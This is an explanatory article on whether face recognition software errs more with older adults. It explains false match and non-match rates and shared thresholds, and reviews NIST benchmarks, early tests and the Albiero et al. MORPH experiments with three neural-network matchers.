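# Does face recognition become less accurate as people get older? Evidence from MORPH and government benchmarks

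## How matching errors are measured and what "age" can mean

Face verification software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, and airport gates use it to compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Since at least 2002, researchers have asked whether the software makes more or fewer mistakes with older adults. Much of the evidence comes from MORPH, a research dataset of dated photographs that its makers collected from public records to study facial ageing. Much of the rest comes from continuing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) and now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

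Results from these sources can seem to contradict each other. Some studies count false matches (different people judged to be the same person), while others count false non-matches (the same person judged to be different people), and they choose the similarity score required for a match in different ways. "Age" sometimes means how old a person is and sometimes how old their photograph is.

### From two photographs to a decision

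A matcher is an algorithm that compares the faces in two images. It finds each face and lines it up in a standard position. A neural network then turns each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the network has learned to use to tell people apart. The matcher compares the two vectors and produces a similarity score. If the score is at or above a chosen threshold, the system declares a match. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (Albiero, Bowyer and colleagues, 2019) used three matchers, whose vectors hold 128, 512 and 2,048 numbers. Its similarity score was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows.

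The network does not need to have been trained on photos of either person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's large study of differences between groups of people, describes it as a generic extractor of identity information that usually works on people who were not in its training data.

A similarity score means little by itself. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the example of a pair of photographs of John Lennon that one recent algorithm scores at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on either algorithm. A 2014 algorithm gives the same pair 2,521, but nearly half of all pairs of different people score at least that high on it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that a score is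 also not the probability that both photographs show the same person. The system's owner has to choose a threshold for the particular algorithm, and that choice is a matter of policy.

### Two errors that trade against each other

Two images of one person form a genuine pair, and images of two different people form an impostor pair, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Each kind of pair can go wrong in one way, which gives two error rates at a threshold T:

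- False match rate: FMR(T) = impostor pairs scoring at or above T ÷ all impostor pairs
- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = genuine pairs scoring below T ÷ all genuine pairs

The true positive rate is 1 − FNMR, where FNMR is the false non-match rate. When face recognition controls a door, a false non-match is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false match lets a stranger in. How much each error matters depends on how often impostors try to get in. Grother and colleagues note that at some doors impostors almost never try, so only the FNMR is of interest there.

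Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. As an invented example, suppose impostor and genuine scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 6 respectively.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.1% |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.6% |

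Real systems aim at false match rates across this whole range. Apple claims about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, according to Grother. Measuring rates this small requires many comparisons. If a tester finds no false match in M independent comparisons, the rate is probably below 3/M, so showing that a rate is below even 1 in 10,000 requires at least 30,000 impostor pairs, and more if the same images recur in many pairs. Grother and colleagues compared each of some 442,000 photographs with about as many photographs of other people, producing 195 billion impostor scores.

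Identification (1:N), in which a system searches for one face in a database of N people, is measured by different error rates than verification (1:1). The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them. Searching is harder than verifying because the algorithm has to give every wrong entry a low score. If a search amounts to N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is 63% for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and a database of 10,000 people. Some search algorithms work differently and need separate tests. In police investigations, the operator often uses no threshold and has a person look through the top candidates, so the false positive rate is 100%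 by design. For these reasons, a miss rate from a search does not translate directly into an FNMR.

### ROC curves and d-prime

Each row of the table above is one point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the FMR as the threshold changes. A higher curve means a more accurate matcher. The FMR axis is usually logarithmic because the rates that matter in practice are small.

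*Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) explains that the method comes from signal detection theory. It works for people as well as software. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), volunteers rated pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person), and the researchers computed true and false positive rates at each of six cut-offs.

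Signal detection theory also supplies a single number, d-prime, for how far apart the genuine and impostor scores lie:

d′ = (μ_G − μ_I) / √((σ_G² + σ_I²) / 2)

Here μ_G and μ_I are the mean genuine and impostor scores, and σ_G and σ_I are their standard deviations. In the invented example, d′ is 6. This measure describes the overlap accurately only if both distributions are normal, and real ones are not quite normal. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) reports d-prime only for a neural network whose scores were closer to normal, because the score distributions of two commercial matchers had such odd shapes. False matches also come from the extreme upper tail of the impostor scores, which a mean and a standard deviation describe poorly.

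### The same threshold or the same false match rate

An ROC curve does not normally show which threshold produced each point. This is fine for comparing two matchers on the same photographs, but it is a problem for comparing two groups of people on the same matcher, because the groups may reach the same FMR at different thresholds.

In the earlier example, the threshold is 3.72 and the FMR for younger people is 1 in 10,000. Suppose older people's impostor scores have the same spread but average 0.3 higher. An older impostor pair then needs to score only 3.42 standard deviations above the average for its group to pass, and about 3.1 in 10,000 do. Suppose older people's genuine scores also average 0.3 higher.

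| | Younger | Older |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FMR at the shared threshold of 3.72 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 3.1 in 10,000 |
| FNMR at the shared threshold | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Threshold that gives the group an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 4.02 |
| FNMR at the group's own threshold | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| d-prime | 6 | 6 |

The two groups have identical ROC curves and d-primes, but this system would produce three times as many false matches among older people. If only the impostor scores had shifted, comparing the groups at equal FMR would mislead in a different way. It would show an FNMR of 2.4% for older people and 1.1% for younger people, even though at the threshold actually in use the groups have the same FNMR and differ only in false matches.

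Deployed systems nearly always use one threshold for everybody because, as NIST explains, they usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues therefore criticise most academic studies for reporting false non-matches at a fixed FMR, and they ask for both error rates for each group at the same threshold. A difference in an error rate between groups at that threshold is called a demographic differential. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) makes the same objection to ROC curves, which can make an unfair system look fair by allowing each group its own threshold.

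This happens with real matchers too. Krishnapriya and colleagues compared African-American and Caucasian photographs from MORPH using four matchers. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for each group, two matchers looked more accurate on Caucasian faces and two on African-American faces. At a shared threshold in the normal operating range, all four produced more false matches and generally fewer false non-matches for African-Americans. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reports that, in three datasets, the threshold that gave men an FMR of 1 in 100,000 gave women an FMR of roughly 1 in 10,000.

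Comparing groups at equal FMR shows how well a matcher could tell the members of each group apart if someone tuned the threshold for that group. A developer may well want to know this, but it is a poor guide to how the matcher will perform at an airport gate.

### Three quantities that go by the name of age

A 70-year-old woman might carry a passport with a photograph taken when she was 61. Her subject age, meaning her age when photographed, is 61 in that picture and 70 in a new one taken today. The elapsed time between the two pictures is nine years. If a 45-year-old stranger tries to travel on her passport, the stranger's new photograph and her passport photograph form an impostor pair with an age difference of 16 years, because she was 61 in hers.

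Elapsed time matters for genuine pairs and so affects the FNMR. The age difference between two people matters for impostor pairs and so affects the FMR. Subject age can affect both rates.

A subject's age is easy to confuse with the time elapsed between photographs. If the older people in a test have older reference photographs, their FNMR may be high because of the age of the photographs. Grother and colleagues treat age as a demographic factor that can affect accuracy even when two photographs were taken around the same time. They treat ageing separately, as a slow process that happens to everyone. Researchers can separate the two effects by varying both. In their teaching slides, *NIST Symposium*, Grother, Ngan and Watson arrange search errors in a grid, with age at enrolment down one side and the years between photographs, from 10 to 15, along the other. Albiero and colleagues plot average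 genuine scores against elapsed time for each age group.

The age difference within impostor pairs can change an FMR a good deal, though it gets less attention. A test that pairs people at random will often compare a man of 25 with a woman of 70, whom almost any matcher can tell apart. Grother and colleagues found that, within each country of birth they studied, the FMR rose more than tenfold when they replaced random pairs with pairs of the same age group, sex and country. They consider the matched pairs more realistic because someone travelling on a stolen passport would choose one whose owner looked similar to them. An FMR for "older people" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whom the testers paired them with.

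NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the main study, gives the FMR for every combination of five age groups at one fixed threshold per algorithm. The figures on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page compare only people who share an age group, a sex and a region of birth. Each algorithm again has one threshold for everyone, set to give an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. NIST's oldest group runs from 65 to 99 and its young adult group only from 20 to 35, so two people in the oldest group can be much further apart in age. If anything, that should make them easier to tell apart.

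### Which study can answer which question

A cross-sectional study compares different people in different age groups. It can show whether a matcher makes more errors on people in their sixties than on people in their twenties, but the groups may differ in more than age.

A longitudinal study measures how the same people's match scores change across dated photographs. It can show how quickly a reference photograph goes out of date, although people who are photographed repeatedly may not be typical.

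The tests from before neural networks are cross-sectional, and most of them covered genuine pairs or successful searches. They can show whether the matchers of their day recognised older people more or less easily, but they show little about false matches. The later MORPH experiments are also cross-sectional, but they record genuine and impostor scores for every age group on the same set of photographs, so they can show whether a difference between age groups lies in the genuine scores or the impostor scores. Longitudinal studies of genuine pairs can test whether scores fall faster for older people than for younger ones, but they can't measure how often a matcher confuses two older strangers.

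NIST's benchmarks are best suited to answering that last question, for a named algorithm at a fixed threshold. The 2019 study covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images. Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences they measured.

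## Early tests that found older faces easier to recognise

In July and August 2002, ten companies took their face recognition systems to a US naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia, for a government test. For the first time in a test of this kind, the organisers broke down the results by the sex and age of the people in the photographs. Older people were easier to recognise than younger people, and most studies over the next decade and a half had the same result.

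### Visa photographs in 2002

The largest part of the test, which eight of the companies took, used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the US State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003, *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*). The photographs were good for their time, with applicants facing the camera in front of a plain background. Each person's earliest photograph went into a database, which the systems searched using two later photographs of the same person. A search succeeded if the right person ranked first, with no threshold applied.

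The organisers sorted people into five-year age groups by their age in the earliest photograph. They left out the oldest applicants because there were too few. On average, the three best systems identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of people aged 38 to 42. The rate kept rising by about five percentage points per decade until age 63.

Something other than age might have produced this pattern. Each extra year between two photographs lowered the better systems' accuracy by about five points, so elapsed time could explain the 12-point gap only if delays were on average more than two years shorter for the older group, but very few pairs in the test were more than about three years apart. Sex could also have contributed, because the top systems identified men more often than women, by six to nine points. The make-up of the database could matter too, because it held many more young people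 than old ones, which gave a 20-year-old more people of their own age to be confused with.

To control for sex and group size, Phillips and colleagues built a second database with equal numbers of men and women in each age group and the same number of people in every group. Older people were still easier to identify. The difference in how easily men and women were identified also shrank with age in both databases.

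The test did not control which photographs the companies used to train their systems, so the training data may have contributed to the age effect. All eight systems showed the effect, so one company's unusual training data can't explain it, but all eight companies might have trained on similarly skewed collections.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that the main report gives only the rate of successful searches by age, not the rate of false matches. The organisers measured both false matches and false non-matches for men and women. All eight systems had fewer false non-matches for men, but four had fewer false matches for men and four had fewer for women. The age results would not have shown a similar split between older and younger people.

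These systems were also weak by later standards. The best missed 10% of genuine pairs even with a threshold loose enough to let through 1 in 100 impostor pairs.

### How the finding became conventional wisdom

Later studies used other photographs and more elaborate statistics. In *Factors that influence algorithm performance in the Face Recognition Grand Challenge*, Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2009) examined three algorithms on photographs from a research benchmark of the mid-2000s. They fitted a model that relates the probability of verifying someone to several factors at once, including age, sex, facial expression, image resolution and focus. This makes it less likely that an apparent effect of age is really an effect of, say, blurred photographs. According to Albiero and colleagues, the verification rate in this study rose with age.

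However, Beveridge and colleagues also concluded that few factors, if any, affected all the algorithms in the same way and to the same degree. A finding about age from three algorithms was therefore weak evidence about a fourth. These factors changed the verification rate by more than the difference between the two best algorithms.

Much the same group of researchers then reviewed 25 studies from the previous 12 years in *A Meta-Analysis of Face Recognition Covariates* (Lui, Bolme and colleagues, 2009). They reported near-complete agreement that older people are easier to recognise. According to Albiero and colleagues, 20 of the 22 results on age supported this.

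That count makes the evidence look broader than it was. Draper, Beveridge and colleagues explain in *Covariates & Quality Measures*, a set of slides about the review, that they started with more than 100 papers and kept those whose results they could place on a coarse common scale. Only nine of the studies they kept dealt with age. If the 22 results came from those nine studies, many must have shared a study, and probably photographs, with other results. Agreement on a coarse scale is also better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

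In the same slides, Draper and colleagues raise an objection to the research on race, and it applies to age too. Several studies had found East Asian faces easier to recognise than white faces, but they declined to draw a conclusion, partly because the test databases held few East Asian people. A system searching such a database has fewer chances to confuse one East Asian person with another. Similarly, a database with few older people would make older faces seem easier to recognise than they are. The 2002 test avoided this problem by using a balanced database, but it's unclear how many of the other studies did the same.

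The slides call it "conventional wisdom" that older subjects are easier to recognise. According to Albiero and colleagues, a 2018 review by Abdurrahim and colleagues still found general agreement with this view.

### Florida mugshots in 2012

The best-known study from this period, *Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012), used police photographs from Pinellas County, Florida. It examined whether some groups are inherently harder to recognise or only seem so because developers train their software on too few of them. It compared people aged 18 to 30, 30 to 50 and 50 to 70, with a roughly equal mix of sex and race across the three groups.

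The researchers tested six matchers, three of them commercial products. Two others used fixed rules and learned nothing from example faces, so they could not have picked up a bias from training data. One of these, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with a ring of pixels around it, records which are brighter, and counts the resulting patterns in each small patch of the face. The other applies Gabor filters, which respond to edges and textures of different sizes and directions. The sixth matcher, 4SF, was the researchers' own and learned from examples, so they could retrain it on whichever faces they chose.

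The table gives each matcher's FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

| Matcher | Ages 18–30 | Ages 30–50 | Ages 50–70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial A | 8.3% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Commercial B | 13.9% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Commercial C | 23.5% | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| Local binary patterns | 30.6% | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Gabor filters | 38.3% | 31.8% | 34.3% |
| 4SF, trained equally on all ages | 18.5% | 14.4% | 16.4% |

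All six matchers were least accurate on the youngest group. Four of the six were most accurate on the middle group, although commercial matcher A's accuracy on the middle and oldest groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Klare and colleagues tested 2,853 people aged 50 to 70, against about 8,000 in each of the other groups, so that difference is equivalent to about six people in the oldest group. These figures support the claim that adults under 30 were harder to recognise, but they give much weaker support to the claim that people over 50 were easier to recognise than people in their thirties and forties.

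The two matchers that used no training data were also least accurate on young adults, so Klare and colleagues could argue that something about young faces, or at least their photographs, made them difficult. But when they trained 4SF only on people aged 18 to 30, its FNMR fell to 16.7% for that group and rose to 19.3% for people aged 50 to 70, who became the hardest group to recognise. Training data could therefore make older faces harder to recognise than young ones for a trainable matcher, even if it was not the whole cause of the usual pattern.

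The comparison has two other limits. The researchers don't describe any attempt to equalise the time between each person's two photographs, which the 2002 test had shown to matter a good deal. They also set a separate threshold for each age group to give an FMR of 1 in 1,000. An unsuitable shared threshold therefore can't explain the poor results for young adults, but the study doesn't show how many false matches each group would have if the threshold were shared.

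### Eleven camera systems and one matcher

By 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security was running trials, called rallies, of complete systems that photograph and recognise people. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, analysed the first of these trials relevant to age, which tested eleven commercial systems for capturing faces. They ran all the photographs through a single commercial matcher, so any difference between systems came from the cameras and how people used them.

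The researchers compared each new photograph with one taken the same day and with earlier, "historical" photographs of the same person. According to Albiero and colleagues' summary, people aged 20 to 40 and 40 to 85 did about equally well on same-day photographs, but the older group did better against historical ones.

The contrast is informative because a person's face barely changes within a day. If older faces were easier to recognise in general, the older group should have had an advantage on same-day photographs too, unless those comparisons were too easy to reveal one. Perhaps the younger adults had changed more in weight, hair or style since their historical photographs, or those photographs were older or of worse quality. The age groups are also very broad, with a 41-year-old and an 85-year-old in the same one.

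Image quality is a particular concern here, because apparent demographic effects can depend heavily on when and how people were photographed. Sirotin (2021), who co-wrote the study, said in a later talk that genuine pairs scored higher when the subject's face was lighter in the photograph, and that the size of this effect depended on the camera system. Lightness predicted the scores better than race did. Men also scored higher than women when the photographs came from different days, but not when they came from the same day, which is the same pattern as for age. The study measured accuracy by the scores of genuine pairs, so it did not account for false matches.

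### Fewer missed matches but more false ones

Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, presented figures for both errors at a conference in 2017. According to Albiero and colleagues, his figures showed an FNMR of 0.05 for people in their twenties and 0.02 for people in their seventies, with the same threshold for everyone. The older group did much better on this measure, consistent with the earlier studies, but it had a higher FMR than the younger group.

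Both results could occur if the matcher gave higher scores to pairs of older faces, whether or not they showed the same person, as in the invented example of younger and older people at a shared threshold. The matcher may then have been no better at telling older people apart, and it might have been worse if impostor scores rose more than genuine ones. Two error rates at a single threshold aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

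This possibility most weakens the studies based only on genuine pairs, such as Cook and colleagues' trial, because high genuine scores alone do not show that a matcher can tell people apart. It weakens the Florida findings less, since each age group had its own threshold and young adults still had the worst results. The 2002 searches are also less affected, because the right person had to outscore everyone else in the database. The matchers of those years probably were less accurate on young adults.

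Those matchers, however, came before deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. When Albiero and colleagues later tested local binary patterns on MORPH, the method again did worst on young people, but most of their neural-network results showed the opposite. The Washington Post reported in December 2019 that NIST's large study had found elderly people and children more likely to be misidentified than people of other ages.

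## The MORPH experiments with neural-network matchers

Albiero and colleagues tested three neural-network matchers and one older method on the same police photographs from MORPH. Two of the networks were less accurate on people over 50 than on younger adults, while the older method was usually most accurate on the over-50 group. The third network, ArcFace, made by far the fewest errors and was about equally accurate at all ages. But all three networks tended to give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people over 50, which leads to more false matches when one threshold applies to everyone.

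### What MORPH contains

Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington began building MORPH in 2003, and Ricanek and Tesafaye presented it in a 2006 paper. Its first part, Album 1, holds 1,690 scanned photographs of 515 people, taken from 1962 to 1998 (Albert and Ricanek, 2008, *The MORPH Database*). Most later research uses the much larger Album 2, also called MORPH-II. The 2008 academic release of Album 2 contains 55,134 mugshots of 13,617 people, taken from 2003 to late 2007, according to *MORPH-II* (Bingham, Yip and colleagues, 2017). About 85% of the photographs show men and 77% show Black people.

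Many people appear in MORPH several times because police arrested them repeatedly. NIST's catalogue entry, *MORPH Database*, describes people aged 16 to 77, with about four photographs each, taken 164 days apart on average. These short gaps make MORPH unsuitable for modelling how faces change over decades, but they help with comparing age groups because nobody is matched against a very old photograph.

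NIST's *FATE MORPH* test concerns morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces so that either person might pass as the one pictured. It is unrelated to the MORPH dataset.

### Sorting people by age

Comparing age groups requires correct ages, and some of MORPH's are wrong. Albiero and colleagues first removed repeated images and images without a face, which left 53,231 photographs of 13,119 people. Of these people, 1,708 had different birth dates on different photographs. One person had six birth dates, and another had birth dates 32 years apart. If at least 75% of a person's photographs had the same birth date, the researchers applied it to the rest, which resolved 1,364 cases. They dropped the other 344 people and kept 12,775.

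Bingham and colleagues had found the same problem in the full release, where 1,779 people had inconsistent birth dates. The local police department told them that most of the information recorded with a mugshot comes from the person arrested. Neither clean-up could catch someone who gave the same false date every time. Such errors put people into the wrong age group, which would usually make a real difference between groups look smaller rather than create a false one.

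The table shows the three age groups. A person counted in a group only if they had at least two photographs in it. Someone could belong to two groups, for example by turning 30 between arrests.

| | Ages 16–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone: people | 5,778 | 6,532 | 1,074 |
| Everyone: photographs | 21,665 | 25,604 | 3,622 |
| African-American men: people | 4,085 | 4,235 | 726 |
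| African-American men: photographs | 16,799 | 16,891 | 2,387 |
| Caucasian men: people | 833 | 1,140 | 221 |
| Caucasian men: photographs | 2,690 | 4,140 | 837 |

The researchers analysed the two groups of men separately because differences in the mix of race and sex at each age could be mistaken for an effect of age. They did not do the same for women because the data included too few women over 50.

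### Three networks with different training

The three matchers differ in their training photographs and in their loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a network's output is during training.

VGGFace2 is a 50-layer network trained on a photo collection of the same name. For each photograph, it computes a probability for every person in the training set, and training with the standard softmax loss adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct person. The network is never trained directly to compare two faces. Its feature vector comes from a layer just before the one that produces the probabilities.

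FaceNet is trained with a triplet loss, which compares three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. The loss penalises the network unless the vectors for the same-person pair are closer together than those for a different-person pair by at least a set margin. The training photographs came from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity pictures.

ArcFace has 100 layers and was trained on a revised version of MS-Celeb-1M. Like VGGFace2, it was trained to identify the person in each photograph, but with a stricter loss. The network keeps a reference direction for each person in the training set and measures the angle θ between that direction and a photograph's vector. A loss based on angles would normally decrease as cos θ for the correct person increases. ArcFace's loss replaces that cos θ with cos(θ + m), where m is a fixed extra angle. A photograph's vector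 therefore has to lie closer to the correct direction to reach the same loss, which pushes each person's photographs into a tight cluster away from everyone else's.

### Lower accuracy over 50 for two of the three

Testing three matchers on three samples (everyone, African-American men and Caucasian men) produced nine sets of ROC curves. In every set except ArcFace's three, the youngest group had the best curve and the oldest group had the worst. The table gives each age group's true positive rates for VGGFace2 and ArcFace at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

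| Matcher and sample | Ages 16–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGFace2, everyone | 96.94% | 96.94% | 90.51% |
| VGGFace2, African-American men | 97.49% | 97.02% | 94.04% |
| VGGFace2, Caucasian men | 96.30% | 95.71% | 90.81% |
| ArcFace, everyone | 99.89% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| ArcFace, African-American men | 99.89% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| ArcFace, Caucasian men | 99.91% | 99.95% | 99.96% |

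VGGFace2 missed 9.5% of genuine pairs in the over-50 group, about three times the 3.1% it missed in each of the two younger groups. FaceNet's curves followed the same pattern, with a small gap between the young and middle groups and a larger one between the middle and oldest groups. Accuracy therefore seems more likely to drop after 50 than to decline steadily through adult life, although three broad age groups can't show exactly where the drop begins.

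The gap between VGGFace2's best and worst age groups was 3.5 percentage points among African-American men and 6.4 among everyone. The mix of race and sex may account for some of the larger gap, but a gap remained in both groups of men.

### Why the gap comes mainly from impostor pairs

For all three matchers and all three samples, the oldest group had the highest impostor scores. The middle group had the lowest, and the youngest was in between. Genuine scores differed less. They were generally best for the youngest group, and Albiero and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the middle and oldest groups.

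The oldest group did worse than the middle group because the matcher gave higher scores to pairs of different older people. Genuine pairs, which show the same person twice, scored similarly in both groups. Reducing the oldest group's false match rate to 1 in 10,000 required a higher threshold, and more of its genuine pairs fell below it. If genuine scores were normally distributed and identical in the two groups, a fall in the true positive rate from 96.94% to 90.51% would require a threshold about 0.56 standard deviations higher.

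With a shared threshold, most of this gap would show up as extra false matches among people over 50, as in the earlier example where only the impostor scores shifted.

The one exception to this pattern was VGGFace2 on Caucasian men. The oldest group did not need the highest threshold, but its true positive rate was still about five percentage points below the middle group's. Lower genuine scores must explain at least part of that gap. The sample included only 221 men over 50, so it is weak evidence that Caucasian men differ from African-American men in this way.

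### The most accurate matcher does not fit the title

*Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age? Deep Face Matchers Say No* states in its abstract that accuracy is lower for older people and higher for younger people. The ROC results for ArcFace, the best of the three matchers, do not support that, because it was slightly more accurate on older people. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it missed 0.05% of genuine pairs in the oldest group and 0.11% in the youngest.

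Albiero and colleagues say in their discussion that ArcFace was basically "at ceiling" for every age group, and the data are consistent with that. The 3,622 photographs of people over 50 make at least 4,400 genuine pairs, so an FNMR of 0.05% could be as few as two missed pairs, which one mislabelled photograph could produce. The test was too easy to show whether ArcFace's FNMR rises or falls with age.

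A stricter threshold would make the test harder, but MORPH has too few older people to set a much stricter one reliably. Comparing every photograph in the oldest group with every other gives about 6.5 million impostor pairs. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, about 650 of these would be false matches, which is enough to place the threshold fairly well. At 1 in 1,000,000, there would be only six or seven, and they might all involve the same few faces.

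ArcFace still needed a higher threshold for the oldest group than for the others. Its genuine scores were so far above its impostor scores that raising the threshold made it reject almost no additional genuine pairs. At any shared threshold in this range, though, it would produce more false matches between people over 50 than between younger adults. Its ROC curves don't show this difference.

So the title is right about FaceNet and VGGFace2. For ArcFace, the claim that survives is a narrower one about impostor scores.

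### Group size and elapsed time

The oldest group was much smaller than the others, so the researchers checked whether its size could explain its results. They drew 860 people at random from each age group, computed each group's ROC curve, and repeated this 100 times. They ranked each group's 100 curves by the area under them between FMRs of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and used the 5th and 95th to mark a 90% interval. Accuracy was still generally much worse for the oldest group. The intervals for the young and middle groups overlapped, so the small differences between those groups may be due to chance.

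This check rules out group size as the cause, but it makes the results for older people look more certain than they are. Each draw took 860 of the same 1,074 people, so the draws were nearly alike. For a simple average, an interval made this way is only about half as wide as it should be. Correcting for this would not overturn VGGFace2's result. If each older person counts as one independent trial, the standard error of the 90.51% is about 0.9 percentage points, and the gap is more than six points.

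Resampling also cannot show whether the people in MORPH are typical. Those over 50 are mostly Black men who were arrested more than once, and nobody has shown that their faces age like those of older people in general.

Longer gaps between photographs can't explain why older people had lower scores for genuine pairs. Albiero and colleagues grouped these pairs by the time between the two photographs and compared average scores by age within each group. For the same elapsed time, the oldest people generally had the lowest scores and the youngest had the highest, with all three matchers. Albert and Ricanek suggest a possible reason, which is that a face may change very little between a person's twenties and thirties but significantly between their fifties and sixties.

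The researchers also looked at the age difference between the two people in each impostor pair. In the young and middle groups, scores fell slightly as this difference grew, as one would expect. In the oldest group they stayed about the same, and in one case rose a little, so a man of 52 scored about as similar to a stranger of 68 as to a stranger of 53. Albiero and colleagues had no explanation for this. Signs of age that most people over 50 share, such as wrinkles and sagging skin, may have raised the networks' similarity scores, but the experiment did not test that.

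### An older method on the same photographs

Most earlier studies had found older people easier to recognise, so the new result could have come from either the new matchers or something peculiar to MORPH. Albiero and colleagues could not run their networks on the Florida police photographs from Klare and colleagues' study because the photographs were no longer available. Instead, they rebuilt one of that study's matchers, local binary patterns, and ran it on MORPH.

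The old pattern returned, as the youngest group had the worst ROC curve in all three samples and the oldest group had the best in two of them. Overall accuracy was much lower than the networks'. MORPH's photographs of older people are therefore harder to match only for some kinds of software, so the change must have something to do with the matchers.

An earlier experiment on Album 1 also found older people easier to recognise. Albert and Ricanek used principal component analysis, a method that predates neural-network matchers and describes each face as a mixture of a few standard patterns, to search for people using photographs taken up to five years after their first one. It found 34% of those who were under 18 in the first photograph, 42% of those aged 18 to 29, 45% of those in their thirties and 80% of those in their forties. The last figure probably rests on few people, because the average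 age in Album 1 was 27. Older people are also easier to find in a database of mostly young people.

Not every neural network reversed the pattern seen with earlier matchers. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) lists a 2016 deep-learning study by El Khiyari and a colleague that used MORPH and found lower verification accuracy for people aged 18 to 30.

Albiero and colleagues discuss two other studies that disagree with theirs at least in part. Cao and colleagues, who created the VGGFace2 collection, reported that the matcher recognised people aged 34 and over more accurately than younger people. Their test had only 100 people, and when Albiero and colleagues looked at the 20 images of the first person, they found duplicates, wrong identities and wrong age labels. Lu and colleagues tested four deep-learning matchers on pictures from the web and found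 that accuracy rose until about age 50 and then fell. Online workers had guessed the ages, and the pictures varied in pose and lighting, but VGGFace2 and FaceNet showed the same drop after 50 on MORPH.

### Whether scarce older faces in training cause the gap

Collections of celebrity photographs contain relatively few older faces, so a network trained on them may have had fewer examples of older people to learn from. Under-representation in the training images can shift an algorithm's scores for one group relative to others, and NIST names it as a possible cause of unequal false match rates. The higher impostor scores of people over 50 in MORPH are a shift of this kind.

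The training collections lack reliable ages, so Albiero and colleagues used another neural network to estimate the age of each face. They classed faces with an estimated age of 34 or under as young, 35 to 54 as middle-aged, and 55 or over as old.

| Training collection | Matcher | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGFace2 | VGGFace2 | 32.5% | 55.9% | 11.6% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | FaceNet | 35.2% | 53.1% | 11.7% |
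| MS-Celeb-1M, revised | ArcFace | 28.6% | 56.1% | 15.3% |

These shares are rough because the age estimates were off by an average of 8.55 years when the researchers tested them on MORPH. Older faces were clearly scarce, but accuracy did not simply follow the shares. More than half of the images showed middle-aged people, yet the youngest group usually had the best ROC curves. FaceNet's collection had slightly more images of older people than ArcFace's (0.99 million against 0.89 million), but FaceNet still did noticeably worse on older faces.

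The researchers then changed the training data, first by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new images. For each age group they assembled a set with the same number of people and images, about 309,000 images from the VGGFace2 collection and about 349,000 from the revised MS-Celeb-1M. They fine-tuned each matcher on images from the collection it had not been trained on. The table shows true positive rates for everyone, again at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

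| Matcher | Fine-tuned on | Ages 16–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGFace2 | nothing (original) | 96.94% | 96.94% | 90.51% |
| VGGFace2 | young faces | 92.32% | 87.30% | 81.39% |
| VGGFace2 | middle-aged faces | 93.24% | 90.44% | 85.64% |
| VGGFace2 | old faces | 88.54% | 86.67% | 80.75% |
| ArcFace | nothing (original) | 99.89% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| ArcFace | young faces | 98.39% | 98.47% | 95.08% |
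| ArcFace | middle-aged faces | 98.19% | 98.33% | 95.77% |
| ArcFace | old faces | 99.37% | 99.37% | 99.27% |

As the abstract reports, fine-tuning on additional images of older people lowered accuracy for the oldest group, but fine-tuning on any age group lowered accuracy for everybody. The researchers attribute this to the small number of people and images. It is fairer to ask which of the three sets of images was best for older people.

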